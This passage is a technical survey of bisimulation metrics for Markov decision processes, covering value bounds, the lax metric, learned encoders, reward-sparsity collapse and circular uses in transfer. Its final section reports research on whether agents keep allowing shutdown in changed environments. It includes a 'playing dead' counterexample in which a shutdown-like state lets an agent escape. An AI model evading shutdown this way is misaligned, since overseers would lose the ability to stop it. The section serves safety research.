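Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, there is only one action, the reward in x is x, and each step doubles x until it reaches 1. The rewards are smooth, but L_P = 2 and γL_P = 1.8. State 0 never moves and is worth 0. State 1/1024 reaches 1 after ten steps and is worth 3.92. For states still closer to 0, the ratio of the value gap to the distance on the line grows without limit, so no constant K can bound the value gap by K times that distance. The bisimulation metric still works for this process, because the rewards are bounded and both rewards and transitions are continuous. It puts 0 and 1/1024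 at distance 3.92, which equals the gap in their values.

The two kinds of result meet when γL_P is below 1. Applying F with c = γ to the distance Kρ gives at most L_Rρ + γL_P · Kρ, which is exactly Kρ. By the check described above, Kρ is therefore an overestimate of the bisimulation metric, and

|V∗(s) − V∗(t)| ≤ d(s, t) ≤ K ρ(s, t).

For step counting on the corridor, L_R = 1 and L_P = 1, so K = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. For cells 3 and 2, the value gap is 1, the bisimulation distance is 5.26, and the step count gives a bound of 10. The constant is far above the true value of 1, but we can work it out without solving the MDP. It also takes much less computation than the metric, because it needs only a single pass over the model.

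The paper's condition for the value of a fixed policy is stricter. It requires γL_P(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_π measures how fast the policy's action probabilities change with the state. L_π is finite only if the policy is continuous, and when the states form a continuum and there are finitely many actions, a continuous deterministic policy must take the same action everywhere. A robot that turns left on one side of a line and right on the other therefore violates the condition.

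The distance ρ can be defined before any reward is, which may make it attractive for transferring a reward to new states. But L_R is a property of a reward already defined on all the states in question. If the target space has no reward yet, any value given for L_R is an assumption about the reward one is about to choose.

### Merging states, and the factor 1/(1 − γ)

A small distance between two states limits the error of copying a value from one to the other. Merging states into clusters is riskier because an error in one cluster affects the values of every cluster that leads to it.

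Ferns and colleagues build the merged MDP by averaging. A cluster's reward under an action is the mean over its members, and so is its probability of moving to each other cluster. If every member lies within ε of a seed state, any two members are at most 2ε apart. Let E be the largest error in value over all states. One round of averaging contributes at most 2ε/c_R, and the values of the next clusters contribute at most γE. So E ≤ 2ε/c_R + γE, which gives

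|V∗(C) − V∗(s)| ≤ 2ε / (c_R(1 − γ)) for every state s in cluster C.

With the recommended weight c_R = 1 − γ, the factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in the bound. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε. Distances go up to 1 and values up to 10, so the bound guarantees nothing when the tolerance ε is 0.05 or more.

The paper also gives a sharper bound that replaces 2ε with actual average distances. Let g(s) be the average distance from s to the members of its cluster, itself included. Then

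c_R |V∗(C) − V∗(s)| ≤ g(s) + (γ/(1 − γ)) · max over all states u of g(u).

Merging cells 1 and 2 of the corridor shows how loose the bounds still are. In the merged cluster, going right reaches cell 3 half the time, so the cluster's value is 8.18. The true values are 8.1 and 9, so the largest error is 0.82. With the unscaled distance, g is 4.74/2 = 2.37 for both cells, and the sharper bound is 2.37 + 9 × 2.37 = 23.7. The cruder bound is 94.7 with either cell as the seed.

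An experiment on a 5 × 5 grid compared both bounds with the true errors. The agent has five actions (four directions and staying put), and each move spreads its probability evenly over adjacent cells. Moving south earns 0.1 to 0.4 depending on the row, moving east earns 0.5 to 0.59 depending on the column, and staying in the southeast corner earns 1. The merged MDP was solved at each tolerance for γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The sharper bound was much tighter than the crude one, but it too became looser as γ rose. Its curve closely followed the shape of the true error, so it may be useful for comparing clusterings even where its value is too large to mean much.

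Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove a version of the bound for fixed policies when c is below γ. This version reduces the factor on ε to 1/(1 − c), but it also includes their correction.

### How loose the bound can be

The theorem guarantees that states a small distance apart have similar values, but states can also be far apart and still have similar values. In the original corridor, the bound is three to six times the actual value gaps.

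Moving the reward makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent earns 1 for any action in the middle cell and nothing at the ends. Both actions lead out of the middle, so the best plan is to step out and back repeatedly. This gives V∗(2) = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. The two ends are mirror images, so they have exactly the same value, V∗(1) = V∗(3) = 4.74.

The distance between cells 1 and 3 is 9. By symmetry, cell 2 is the same distance x from each of them. Cells 1 and 2 have a reward gap of 1, and going right takes them to cells 2 and 3, which are also x apart. So x = 1 + 0.9x, and x = 10. Cells 1 and 3 have no reward gap, but going right takes them to cells 2 and 3, so d(1, 3) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is close to 10, the largest possible distance between any two states, even though an optimal agent has no reason to tell cells 1 and 3 apart.

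This happens because the metric matches actions by their labels. It compares "right" in cell 1, which leads to the reward, with "right" in cell 3, which leads into the wall. If both agents then alternate between left and right, exactly one is in the middle cell at every later step.

### Matching different actions

In *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden remove this defect by letting an action in one state correspond to a different action in the other. Their exact relation, lax bisimulation, relates two states if every action in either has a counterpart in the other with the same reward and the same probability of reaching each class of related states. Ravindran and Barto had earlier defined MDP homomorphisms, which map one MDP to another and may rename actions separately in each state. Taylor and colleagues prove that two states are lax-bisimilar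 exactly when some homomorphism maps them to the same state.

The corresponding metric starts with a distance between state-action pairs:

δ((s, a), (t, b)) = |r(s, a) − r(t, b)| + c · W_d( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, b) ).

(The paper puts separate weights on the two terms, as in the 2004 metric.) For each action a in s, the calculation finds the action b in t that makes δ smallest, then takes the largest of these minima over a. It does the same starting from t, and the larger of the two results is the new distance between s and t. Repeating the calculation leads to a fixed point, as before. This way of comparing two sets by their worst-matched members is the Hausdorff distance.

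With the reward in the middle cell, "right" in cell 1 matches "left" in cell 3, since both lead to cell 2, and "left" in cell 1 matches "right" in cell 3, since both run into a wall. The distance between cells 1 and 3 therefore falls from 9 to 0.

Taylor and colleagues prove that the lax distance lies between the value gap and the original metric. It can't exceed the original metric because matching each action with itself is one of the options. The proof of the lower bound changes one step of the induction. If s is the more valuable state and a is its best action, the value of t is at least that of its action that best matches a, so the value gap is at most the smallest δ over the actions of t. The rest of the proof is unchanged and again requires γ ≤ c.

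| Reward in | Cells | Value gap | Original metric | Lax metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | 3 and 2 | 1.00 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Cell 3 | 2 and 1 | 0.90 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Cell 3 | 3 and 1 | 1.90 | 5.74 | 5.74 |
| Cell 2 | 2 and either end | 0.53 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Cell 2 | 3 and 1 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 0.00 |

Renaming actions handles only symmetry. In the original corridor the lax distances are the same as before, because the metric is still set by the action that is hardest to match, whether or not a sensible agent would take it. The last two columns also still depend on the reward just as much. The lax distance between the ends is 0 when the reward is in the middle and 5.74 when it is in cell 3.

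Under the lax metric, a distance of zero no longer means that the agent should take the same action in both states. In the middle-reward corridor, cells 1 and 3 are at distance zero, but going right is worth 4.74 in cell 1 and 4.26 in cell 3. The metric therefore gives no guarantee about Q∗, and anyone who transfers a policy along with the values has to record which actions correspond.

Taylor and colleagues tested the lax metric on a cross of 25 cells, with a reward of 1 in the centre and four arms of six cells each. Moves go in the intended direction with probability 0.8. No two cells are bisimilar in the ordinary sense, but by symmetry there are only seven kinds of cell: the centre and six rings of four. The error bound for merging cells under the lax metric is 4ε/(c_R(1 − γ)), twice the bound for the ordinary metric, so they halved the lax metric's tolerance to make the comparison fair.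 The number of clusters under the lax metric still fell quickly and levelled off at six or seven. The ordinary metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, even though neighbours can behave quite differently.

### Extrapolating values in random processes

A cross with four identical arms suits the lax metric. For a less favorable test, *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* used 100 randomly generated Garnet MDPs, each with 200 states and five actions. For every state and action, the experimenters picked a number of possible next states between 1 and 200, chose those states at random and gave them random probabilities. Each reward was a random number between 0 and 1.

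They then tested value extrapolation in its simplest form. In each of 50 repetitions per MDP, they revealed the optimal values of a random subset of states and gave every other state the value of its nearest revealed neighbour. They compared the original and lax metrics, the two exact relations turned into 0-or-1 distances, and two distances computed directly from value functions.

The exact relations performed badly because they put nearly every state in its own class. Among the graded distances, the lax metric gave the smallest errors, much smaller than even those of a distance built from Q∗, and the original metric was among the weaker ones. When the experimenters extrapolated Q∗ instead of V∗, the order changed as the theory predicts. The lax metric failed to generalise, and its average error fell only in proportion to the number of states revealed. The original metric generalised, but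 less well than the distances built from value functions. A third test, which merged states into between 1 and 200 clusters and then ran value iteration, again favoured the distance built from Q∗. The paper concludes that the original metric is "too conservative" because it keeps two states apart as long as some sequence of actions can distinguish them.

The way Garnet MDPs are built probably explains much of this. With five independent random rewards per state, two states differ by 0.63 on average under the action where their rewards differ most, and the original metric is at least that large. Their best available rewards differ by only 0.15 on average, and the best reward is a rough guide to the value when an action typically leads to about a hundred different states. Action labels in a Garnet MDP are also arbitrary, so there is no benefit in comparing only actions with the same label.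 In a navigation task, where "left" does much the same thing in most places, the original metric should be at less of a disadvantage.

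## Estimating the distance from samples, and its collapse when rewards are rare

One can compute the metric exactly for a Garnet MDP with 200 states, but a robot that steers by camera may never see the same image twice, so nobody can list its states or write down their transition probabilities. Researchers instead train an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short vector, so that the distance between two vectors approximates the bisimulation distance between their images. The agent learns its policy from these vectors. Ideally, two images that differ only in their background get the same vector, because the background affects neither the rewards nor the agent's movements.

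### The on-policy metric

The maximum over actions is a problem if there is a continuum of actions, as with the torques of a robot arm. Castro's on-policy metric avoids it by comparing two states only under a fixed policy π:

d_π(s, t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γ · W( P_π(· | s), P_π(· | t) ).

Here r_π(s) is the expected reward and P_π(· | s) is the next-state distribution when π chooses the action in s. W is the Wasserstein distance with d_π as its ground metric.

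This metric bounds differences in V_π but not in V∗. Suppose the agent in the three-cell corridor always goes left. It never earns a reward starting from cell 1 or 2, so the on-policy distance between them is 0. This matches their values under the policy, which are both 0, but their optimal values are 8.1 and 9.

The on-policy metric also gives a weaker guarantee about irrelevant detail. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) consider processes in which part of each observation, such as a video playing in the background, changes on its own and never affects the reward. They prove that the original metric assigns distance zero to two observations that differ only in this part. The on-policy metric does the same if the policy ignores the background, but even an optimal policy may not ignore it. If two actions are equally good but one gives its reward now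 and the other later, an optimal policy may take the first when the background is dark and the second when it is light. The immediate rewards then differ, so the distance can be positive.

### Training an encoder to match the distance

In 2021 Amy Zhang and colleagues built Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), an agent based on this metric. During training, DBC samples pairs of transitions from its stored experience. The target for each pair is the gap between the two rewards plus γ times the distance between the predicted next vectors. DBC then adjusts the encoder to reduce the squared difference between this target and the current distance between the two states' vectors. This roughly approximates applying the operator F repeatedly.

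A learned model predicts each next vector as a Gaussian distribution. The 2-Wasserstein distance averages squared distances and takes the square root. DBC uses it to compare two such predictions because it has a simple formula for Gaussians. If the coordinates are independent, the distance between predictions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ is √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²).

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that DBC no longer meets the conditions under which a unique metric provably exists. It uses the 2-Wasserstein distance and a learned model, and it measures distances between vectors differently in the encoder and inside the Wasserstein term. If a unique metric does exist, the bound on V_π still holds with the 2-Wasserstein distance, because that distance is never smaller than the 1-Wasserstein distance.

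Learning errors weaken the guarantee much more. Suppose we merge states whose learned distance is at most 2ε, with c = γ, rewards between 0 and 1, and the ordinary Wasserstein distance. The error in V_π is then at most

[ 2ε + E_d + (2E_r + 2γE_P)/(1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ),

where E_d, E_r and E_P are the largest errors in the learned distance, the rewards and the transition model. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the bound multiplies the reward error by 20,000. An error of 0.005 is enough to make the bound 100, which is the largest value any state can have. The three errors are also maxima over all states, whereas training reduces an average. The theorem therefore shows which errors matter, but it is unlikely to certify a trained encoder.

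### Sampling pairs of next states

MICo, which Castro and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids the transport problem altogether. It draws the two next states independently:

u_π(s, t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γ · E[ u_π(s′, t′) ], with s′ and t′ drawn independently.

One observed next state from each of the two states is enough to estimate the second term, so MICo needs no transition model. The Wasserstein distance is a minimum over couplings, and drawing the next states independently is one such coupling, so u_π is never smaller than d_π. The bound on V_π therefore still holds, although it may be looser.

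However, a state can now be at a positive distance from itself. Suppose we add a starting cell to the corridor. It gives no reward, and any move from it leads to cell 2 or cell 3 with equal probability. Elsewhere the agent always goes right. Two independent draws of the next cell differ half the time, and cells 2 and 3 are at distance 1, so the starting cell's MICo distance from itself is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Its distances from cells 1 and 2 are also 0.45. Because these three distances are equal, we could not use them in a nearest-neighbour estimate to pick out the cell with the same value as the starting cell.

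MICo's encoder allows a state to have a nonzero distance from itself by adding half the squared length of each vector to a term for the angle between them. A later variant, SimSR, uses one minus the cosine of the angle, which makes self-distance zero again. But this distance never exceeds 2, so it cannot match a target distance such as 5. Luo and colleagues note that an encoder matching the target distances exactly may therefore not exist.

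### How rare rewards collapse the representation

At the start of training, an agent may not have found any reward. Every difference in reward it observes between states is then zero, and so is every on-policy distance. The original metric would still separate states by rewards that the agent could earn but hasn't yet.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong calculate how small the average distance becomes when rewards are rare and transitions are deterministic. If two states are drawn independently from those the policy visits in the long run, their successors have the same distribution, so the mean distance D and the mean reward gap G satisfy D = G + cD, or D = G/(1 − c). If the agent earns 1 on one step in a thousand and nothing otherwise, G is about 0.002. At c = 0.99 the mean distance is then 0.2, although distances could be as large as 100. In a test on Cartpole, where an agent balances a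 pole on a cart, the ratio of D to G in the learned vectors settled at the predicted 1/(1 − c).

The value guarantee still holds after a collapse, since an agent that never receives a reward has the same value everywhere. The collapse does harm when the policy takes these vectors as input, because the agent must then act the same way in any two images that share a vector. If reaching the reward requires different actions in those images, the agent may never find the reward that would separate them. The convergence proof for DBC assumes that the policy keeps improving, which a collapsed encoder can prevent.

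Learned distances can also grow without bound. If the transition model keeps predicting vectors that are further apart than the current ones, the targets grow, the encoder learns to match them, and the next targets are larger still.

### Which remedies add information

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong combine three remedies. The first caps the length of every vector, including predicted ones, at half the largest distance the metric allows. This stops vectors from growing without limit, but it adds no information beyond the range of the rewards and does nothing to keep them apart.

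The second is an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching states that the transition model predicted badly. It adds information about the dynamics to the reward, but the distance then bounds differences in value under the combined reward rather than the original one. The bonus also depends on the encoder's vectors, so it has to work before the encoder collapses completely. After that, the next vector is trivial to predict and the bonus vanishes.

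The third remedy, inverse dynamics, trains a second network to predict the agent's action from two consecutive vectors. It uses no reward, and it penalises an encoder that discards what the agent's actions change. The encoder should leave out most background detail, which the agent cannot influence. However, the encoder now has two objectives, so its distances may not match the metric.

The Cartpole experiments shrank the range of pole angles that earn a reward to 1% of its usual size and added random numbers, up to twice as many as there are state variables. Without this noise, DBC failed, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that uses no state distance, solved the task. Capping the size of the vectors made DBC perform as well as SAC, so DBC had failed because its vectors exploded. With the noise, SAC also failed, but DBC with both the cap and the intrinsic reward succeeded.

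On Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, no method without the intrinsic reward solved the task. Even SAC, which uses no bisimulation distance, failed, so poor exploration may explain these failures as well as collapse does. DBC with the intrinsic reward but without the cap was unstable, and adding inverse dynamics made learning faster and steadier. These results support combining the remedies, but they don't show that collapse caused the failures.

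### Revised distances from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the on-policy metric compares only average rewards. In their example, two states each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, but through different actions, and the metric puts them at distance zero. They instead choose an action independently in each state and average the absolute difference between the rewards, which gives a distance of about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. Their bound on V_π still holds. But under the new definition each of these states is also at least 0.5 from itself, so most of the 0.59 doesn't reflect a difference between them. The old distance of zero also matched the states' values, which are equal under the policy.

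They also encode state-action pairs and let training adjust the transition weight c. To test the changes, they added the distances to DrQ-v2, a standard algorithm for learning from images, and ran nine image-based control tasks with three random seeds each. The original MICo and SimSR each did worse than plain DrQ-v2 on seven tasks, while the revised versions beat it on eight and nine tasks, respectively. On a task of reaching a small target, MICo's score rose from 307 to 963 and SimSR's from 95 to 857, while DrQ-v2 scored 572. The DrQ-v2 scores came from an earlier paper, so comparisons with them are less reliable than those between the old and new versions.

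The new reward gap probably explains little of this improvement, because MICo's training already uses the absolute gap between two sampled rewards, which in effect averages the gaps in the same way. The other two changes are more likely causes, and removing either usually lowered the scores. A learned c can also fall below γ, and the value guarantee then no longer holds. None of the three changes prevents collapse before the first reward, when every gap is zero under either definition.

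Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this collapse in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*. They train a network to predict rewards as a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation σ cannot fall below a set minimum, and they use the gap between two random draws from the predictions in the distance. Where all rewards are zero, two draws still differ by 2σ/√π on average, so the distances stay positive.

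A positive distance can still be uninformative, though. If σ is the same everywhere and the predicted mean is zero, the equation has a solution in which every pair of states, including a state and itself, is at distance 2σ/(√π(1 − c)). Useful differences must come from variation in the predictions. The predictor trains on discounted sums of several future rewards. Once the agent has found a reward, these sums can separate the states on the way to it from others. But the proof of the value bound assumes that the predictor is right on average about the immediate reward, and this training target violates that assumption.

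In a direct comparison on three robot tasks with rare rewards, using predicted rewards instead of real ones in the metric led to much better results on most tasks. The full method also gives the agent a bonus based on how its distance from an average state changes. The method's best success rate at picking an object out of a hole was 93%, compared with 76% for the strongest competing method and 50% for RAP, an earlier method with a bisimulation-style distance.

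Liang and colleagues also tested the bonus in mazes without reward. In one maze the agent covered 87% of the area in 100,000 steps, compared with 71% for the best competing method. For these tests they trained no encoder and computed distances directly from the agent's low-dimensional state. With no reward to predict, the useful part of the distance probably came from the maze coordinates.

### How much the distance contributes

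Luo and colleagues compared five methods that learn a distance (DBC, DBC with capped vectors, MICo, RAP and SimSR) with two that do not, SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP trains its encoder to predict the reward and the next vector. They tested the methods on 20 control tasks with numerical observations and 14 with images, under many kinds of noise, for 370 combinations of task and noise.

SimSR did best on numerical observations and RAP on images, while DBC was consistently the worst. SAC and DeepMDP were strong on both. RAP's success is weak evidence about the quality of its distance, because its published settings give the angle term a weight of one millionth, which, according to the study, almost disables metric learning. Much of SimSR's success came from predicting the next vector and normalising vector lengths. With a similar normalisation, DeepMDP's score on a hard finger-turning task rose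 from 168 to 926, compared with 885 for SimSR.

The study also measured how well encoders filter out noise. Its denoising factor is (N − P)/(N + P), where P is the average distance between observations of the same underlying state under different noise, and N is the average distance between randomly chosen observations. The factor is 1 for a perfect encoder and 0 for one that filters nothing.

To isolate the effect of the distance, Luo and colleagues used a SAC agent to collect data on six tasks, then trained a separate encoder on the metric alone. This encoder removed some noise, but less than one trained only to predict its own next vector, a task that uses no reward. Adding the metric to that prediction task generally brought no improvement.

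The results also show that rare rewards don't always cause a collapse. In one task the agent must swing a pole upright and earns a reward only near the top. Under the strongest noise, SAC scored 0 out of 1,000 and DeepMDP 318, while DBC scored 527, DBC with capped vectors 613 and SimSR 844. The study did not test the two remedies that add information, the intrinsic reward and inverse dynamics.

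## Telling circular uses of the metric from sound ones

A distance between states can justify a transfer only if someone can compute it before the transfer. A reader can check this by listing everything that goes into the distance and marking what is already known. The argument is circular if the quantity to be transferred is among the unknowns.

For the bisimulation metric, the list contains the rewards and transition probabilities of the two states and of every state that either can reach. Suppose the designer of the three-cell corridor has set the rewards of cells 1 and 2 to zero but has not yet chosen the reward r of cell 3. The distance between cells 1 and 2 is then 4.74 times |r|, so it is unknown even though both cells have known rewards.

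Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, classify ways of comparing two tasks by what information they need and when it is available. Bisimulation is among the methods that need complete knowledge of both tasks' rewards and transitions. Other methods measure how much an agent gained by reusing what it learned in the source task. They consider this gain the best measure of similarity, but "useless" for choosing a source task if it is known only after the transfer. Some measures need only observed transitions. For example, one can train a model to predict next states in one task and average its errors on the other. This average can be computed before the target has a reward, but a small error alone doesn't imply anything about the reward.

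### Compressing one MDP and extrapolating its values

Compressing an MDP by merging states is a sound use of the metric. The rewards and transitions are known, and the metric can be computed from them without the unknown optimal values.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) bounds how much optimal values change when an MDP is compressed by giving each state the rewards and transitions of a representative state. If no state is further than σ̃ from its representative, the optimal values change by at most σ̃/(1 − γ), half of an earlier bound. Measuring the distance from each state in the original MDP to its counterpart in the compressed one gives a still smaller bound, σ.

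In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, we can let cell 2 represent cell 1. Both cells are then worth 9, so the error for cell 1 is 0.9. The earlier bound is 94.7, the halved bound is 47.4, and σ is 4.74. No value exceeds 10, so only σ is informative.

Extrapolating V∗ from solved states to unsolved ones is sound for the same reason, but it seldom saves work. One round of value iteration takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, far fewer than one round of computing the exact metric, so anyone with enough compute for the metric could have solved the whole MDP. Ferns and colleagues suggest using the metric to prove error bounds for existing approximation methods, which doesn't require computing it.

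### Reusing a policy when both rewards are known

In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, Castro and Precup (2010) solve a small task and use the bisimulation distances between its states and those of a larger task to decide which actions to copy. The larger task already has a reward but no policy. The policy isn't an input to the distance, so this use is not circular either.

Still, Castro later noted that the metric's pessimism gave poor results in policy transfer. The nearest source state may not have the most useful action to copy. Castro and Precup proposed less pessimistic variants, which improved transfer. Copying actions that extend over several steps also worked better than copying only single-step actions.

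Tao and colleagues define the distance between a state s of a source MDP and a state s′ of a target MDP as

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ · W_d( P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a) ) ],

where R₁ and P₁ belong to the source and R₂ and P₂ to the target. They prove that |V₁∗(s) − V₂∗(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′), by the same induction as for a single MDP. They also prove a triangle inequality across three MDPs. The calculation needs only pairs with one state from each MDP, whereas the older approach put both state spaces into one large MDP and compared all pairs.

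Suppose the corridor turns out to have four cells, and the designer has already decided that the reward belongs in the last one. The distance between old cell 3 and new cell 4 is 3.11, although both are worth 10. Two agents, one starting in each of these cells, could both go left three times and then right twice. Both would then be in cell 3, where only the agent in the old corridor earns a reward. If they alternate left and right from there, the difference in their discounted rewards adds up to 5.26, as it did in the three-cell corridor, and discounting that by five steps gives 3.11.

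For a policy that is optimal in the source, Tao and colleagues bound the regret in the target, which is the value lost by following the copied policy instead of the best one. If each target state copies its action from the nearest source state, the regret is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · D, where D is the largest distance from any target state to its nearest source state.

If the policy is not optimal in the source, the bound has a second term, (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the policy's regret in the source. According to Tao and colleagues, the earlier guarantee by Castro and Precup covered only optimal source policies and only the effect of a single copied action.

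In the four-cell corridor, D is 4.26, so the bound is 85. The true regret is zero, because "always go right" is optimal in both corridors. The bound is useless here, since no policy could lose more than 10.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) also tested the bound on pairs of random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. It held in every trial, whereas an earlier measure of the distance between MDPs sometimes fell below the actual regret. Even without the factor 1/(1 − γ), 2D exceeded the regret in all their trials, but they have no proof that it always does.

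This second paper also lets any action in one MDP match any action in the other, as in the lax metric, so the two MDPs can have different sets of actions. The formula for this matching has a minimum and a maximum in the wrong order. As printed, it gives a state a positive distance from itself whenever the state's actions have different effects, which contradicts the paper's theorems.

The paper then applies the distance to a wireless network that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. The researchers generated hundreds of candidate simulations from data recorded on the network and computed each one's distance to a model of the real network. They trained an agent in each simulation and ran it on the real network. The largest regret, measured as lost throughput, rose roughly linearly with the distance. Total variation showed a similar but weaker trend.

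The target reward is an input here too, because the program takes recorded samples of a state, an action, a next state and a reward. This is not a problem, because the operators had already decided that they wanted throughput and could measure it. The paper's sample-size formula assumes the reward is known exactly and counts only the samples needed to estimate transitions. For 20 states, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, an accuracy of 1 at 95% confidence requires about six million samples per state and action.

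### When the target reward is missing

If the task is to extend the reward itself, the target reward R₂ is unknown. The first term of the distance is the reward gap between a source state and a target state, so the distance is undefined until someone supplies R₂, and once they do, there is nothing left to transfer.

When the metric is built from a guess at the target reward, the distance between a source state and a target state is at least the gap between the source state's reward and the guess. Copying the reward of a source state at distance δ therefore changes the guess by at most δ, however wrong the guess is.

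The four-cell corridor shows this for the two reward placements considered earlier, in the last cell and in the third. For each placement, the table gives the nearest cell of the old corridor, its distance, and the reward the new cell would copy from it.

| New cell | Guess: reward in cell 4 | Copied reward | Guess: reward in cell 3 | Copied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old cell 1, at 4.26 | 0 | old cell 1, at 7.29 | 0 |
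| 2 | old cell 1, at 3.84 | 0 | old cell 2, at 8.10 | 0 |
| 3 | old cell 2, at 3.45 | 0 | old cell 3, at 9.00 | 1 |
| 4 | old cell 3, at 3.11 | 1 | old cell 1, at 8.19 | 0 |

Both guesses come back unchanged. Under the second guess, new cell 4 is closest to old cell 1, at the opposite end of the corridor, because neither gives a reward.

The distances are smaller under the first guess, so one possible rule is to choose the target reward that minimises them. In this example, the rule favours cell 4 over cell 3 because new cell 4, like old cell 3, has a wall on its right. It therefore assumes that the reward belongs with the wall, and gives the wrong answer if the designer meant the third cell from the left. The rule can also end in a tie, as it does when the target is a ring.

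### Defining the target reward by a map

A designer can also avoid the undefined reward difference by choosing a map φ from target states to source states and setting R₂(s′, a) = R₁(φ(s′), a). Each target state then has the same reward as its image under φ, and the distance between them is well defined.

Suppose φ respects the dynamics: if the target agent starts in s′ and the source agent starts in φ(s′), then for every action, the image of the next target state has the same distribution as the next source state. The reward gap between a target state and its image is zero, and a transport plan can pair each possible next target state with its own image. The largest distance M between a target state and its image therefore satisfies M ≤ γM, so M is zero, as are all distances in an MDP without reward gaps.

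Every map that respects the dynamics therefore gets distance zero, whatever reward the designer wanted. The tutorial *Categories and all that* (2014) has a corresponding result for transition systems, which record only what states can follow each state. There, a map respects the transitions exactly when the pairs of each state with its image form a bisimulation.

An example with two rings of four cells shows how little this settles. The source ring's cells are numbered 0 to 3 clockwise, and the agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise. It earns 1 for any action in cell 0 and nothing elsewhere. The target ring has the same two actions, and its cells are labelled A, B, C and D clockwise. The designer wants the reward to be in A but has not written this down.

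| Images of A, B, C, D | Cell that gets the reward | Largest distance to an image |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | A | 0 |
| 3, 0, 1, 2 | B | 0 |
| 2, 3, 0, 1 | C | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 0 | D | 0 |
| 1, 0, 2, 3 | B | 9 |

The four rotations all get distance zero, but three of them put the reward in the wrong cell. The last row swaps two neighbouring cells, which breaks the dynamics and gives a distance of 9. All 20 one-to-one maps that are not rotations have positive distances. The metric therefore narrows 24 candidates to four, but a direct check of the transitions would do the same without any reward. A direct check is also stricter, because if the source reward were the same in every cell, the metric would give all 24 maps distance zero, including those that scramble the ring.

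If the reward is misplaced in C, an agent that starts there steps out and back forever. Its value under the misplaced reward is 5.26, the same as the value of cell 0 in the source, as the theorem guarantees. But the agent never visits A, so its value under the intended reward is 0, while the best policy from C would have a value of 4.26.

Letting actions match freely adds four reflections, which exchange clockwise and anticlockwise. Each cell then receives the reward under two of the eight maps, so this does not help to choose a placement. The designer needs information that the dynamics do not contain.

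### Starting from an approximate target reward

If the designer has an estimate of the target reward that is within ε of the true reward for every state and action, the designer can compute the distance from that estimate without circularity. The remaining question is whether this is any better than using the estimate directly.

Direct planning means solving the target MDP with the estimated reward. Each step's reward is wrong by at most ε, so the optimal values are wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.5.

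The metric is more sensitive than the values to errors in the reward. Ferns and colleagues prove that, if the transitions stay the same, changing every reward by at most ε changes each distance by at most 2ε/(1 − c). With c = 0.9 this bound is 20ε, twice the bound on the error in the values, because the two states' rewards may be wrong in opposite directions.

In the three-cell corridor, suppose the estimated rewards are 0, 0 and 1, while the correct rewards are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95. The value of cell 3 is then 9.5 instead of 10, so the error reaches its limit of 0.5. The distance between cells 3 and 1 is 5.16 instead of 5.74.

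If the source reward is exact and only the target reward is an estimate, the factor of 2 disappears. By the triangle inequality of Tao and colleagues, the true distance exceeds the estimated one by at most ε/(1 − γ). Copying a value from source state s to target state s′ then has an error of at most

d̂(s, s′) + ε/(1 − γ),

where d̂ is the distance computed from the estimate. This is the guarantee for direct planning plus d̂, so it is never better. The metric may still help someone who wants to reuse a policy or compress the target, but everything it contains about the target reward came from the estimate.

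### Whether an agent stays safe in a changed environment

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) use distances between MDPs to study a different kind of transfer, namely whether an AI agent that lets people shut it down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters, and use a different distance for each of two kinds of agent.

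A theorem about near-optimal agents uses the bisimulation distance between states of two MDPs. The distance between the MDPs is the largest distance from any state in either one to its nearest neighbour in the other. Suppose that in the original MDP every policy within ε of optimal shuts down after at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently close MDP whose safe states are far enough from all its other states, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down after at most N + 1 steps on average.

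This distance is built from the rewards and transitions of both environments. The argument is not circular, because the unknown, the time to shutdown, is not an input. But it applies only if we know the reward the agent pursues in both environments. Gunter and colleagues say so, and add that their model does not avoid goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a different objective from the one it was trained on. The agent's reward is then the unknown, so nobody can compute the distance.

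The theorem also assumes that the safe states of the new environment are already known. A counterexample called "playing dead" shows why the metric can't identify them. It adds a state that resembles shutdown, except that one action there earns a tiny reward and has a small chance of letting the agent out. Every move that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state.

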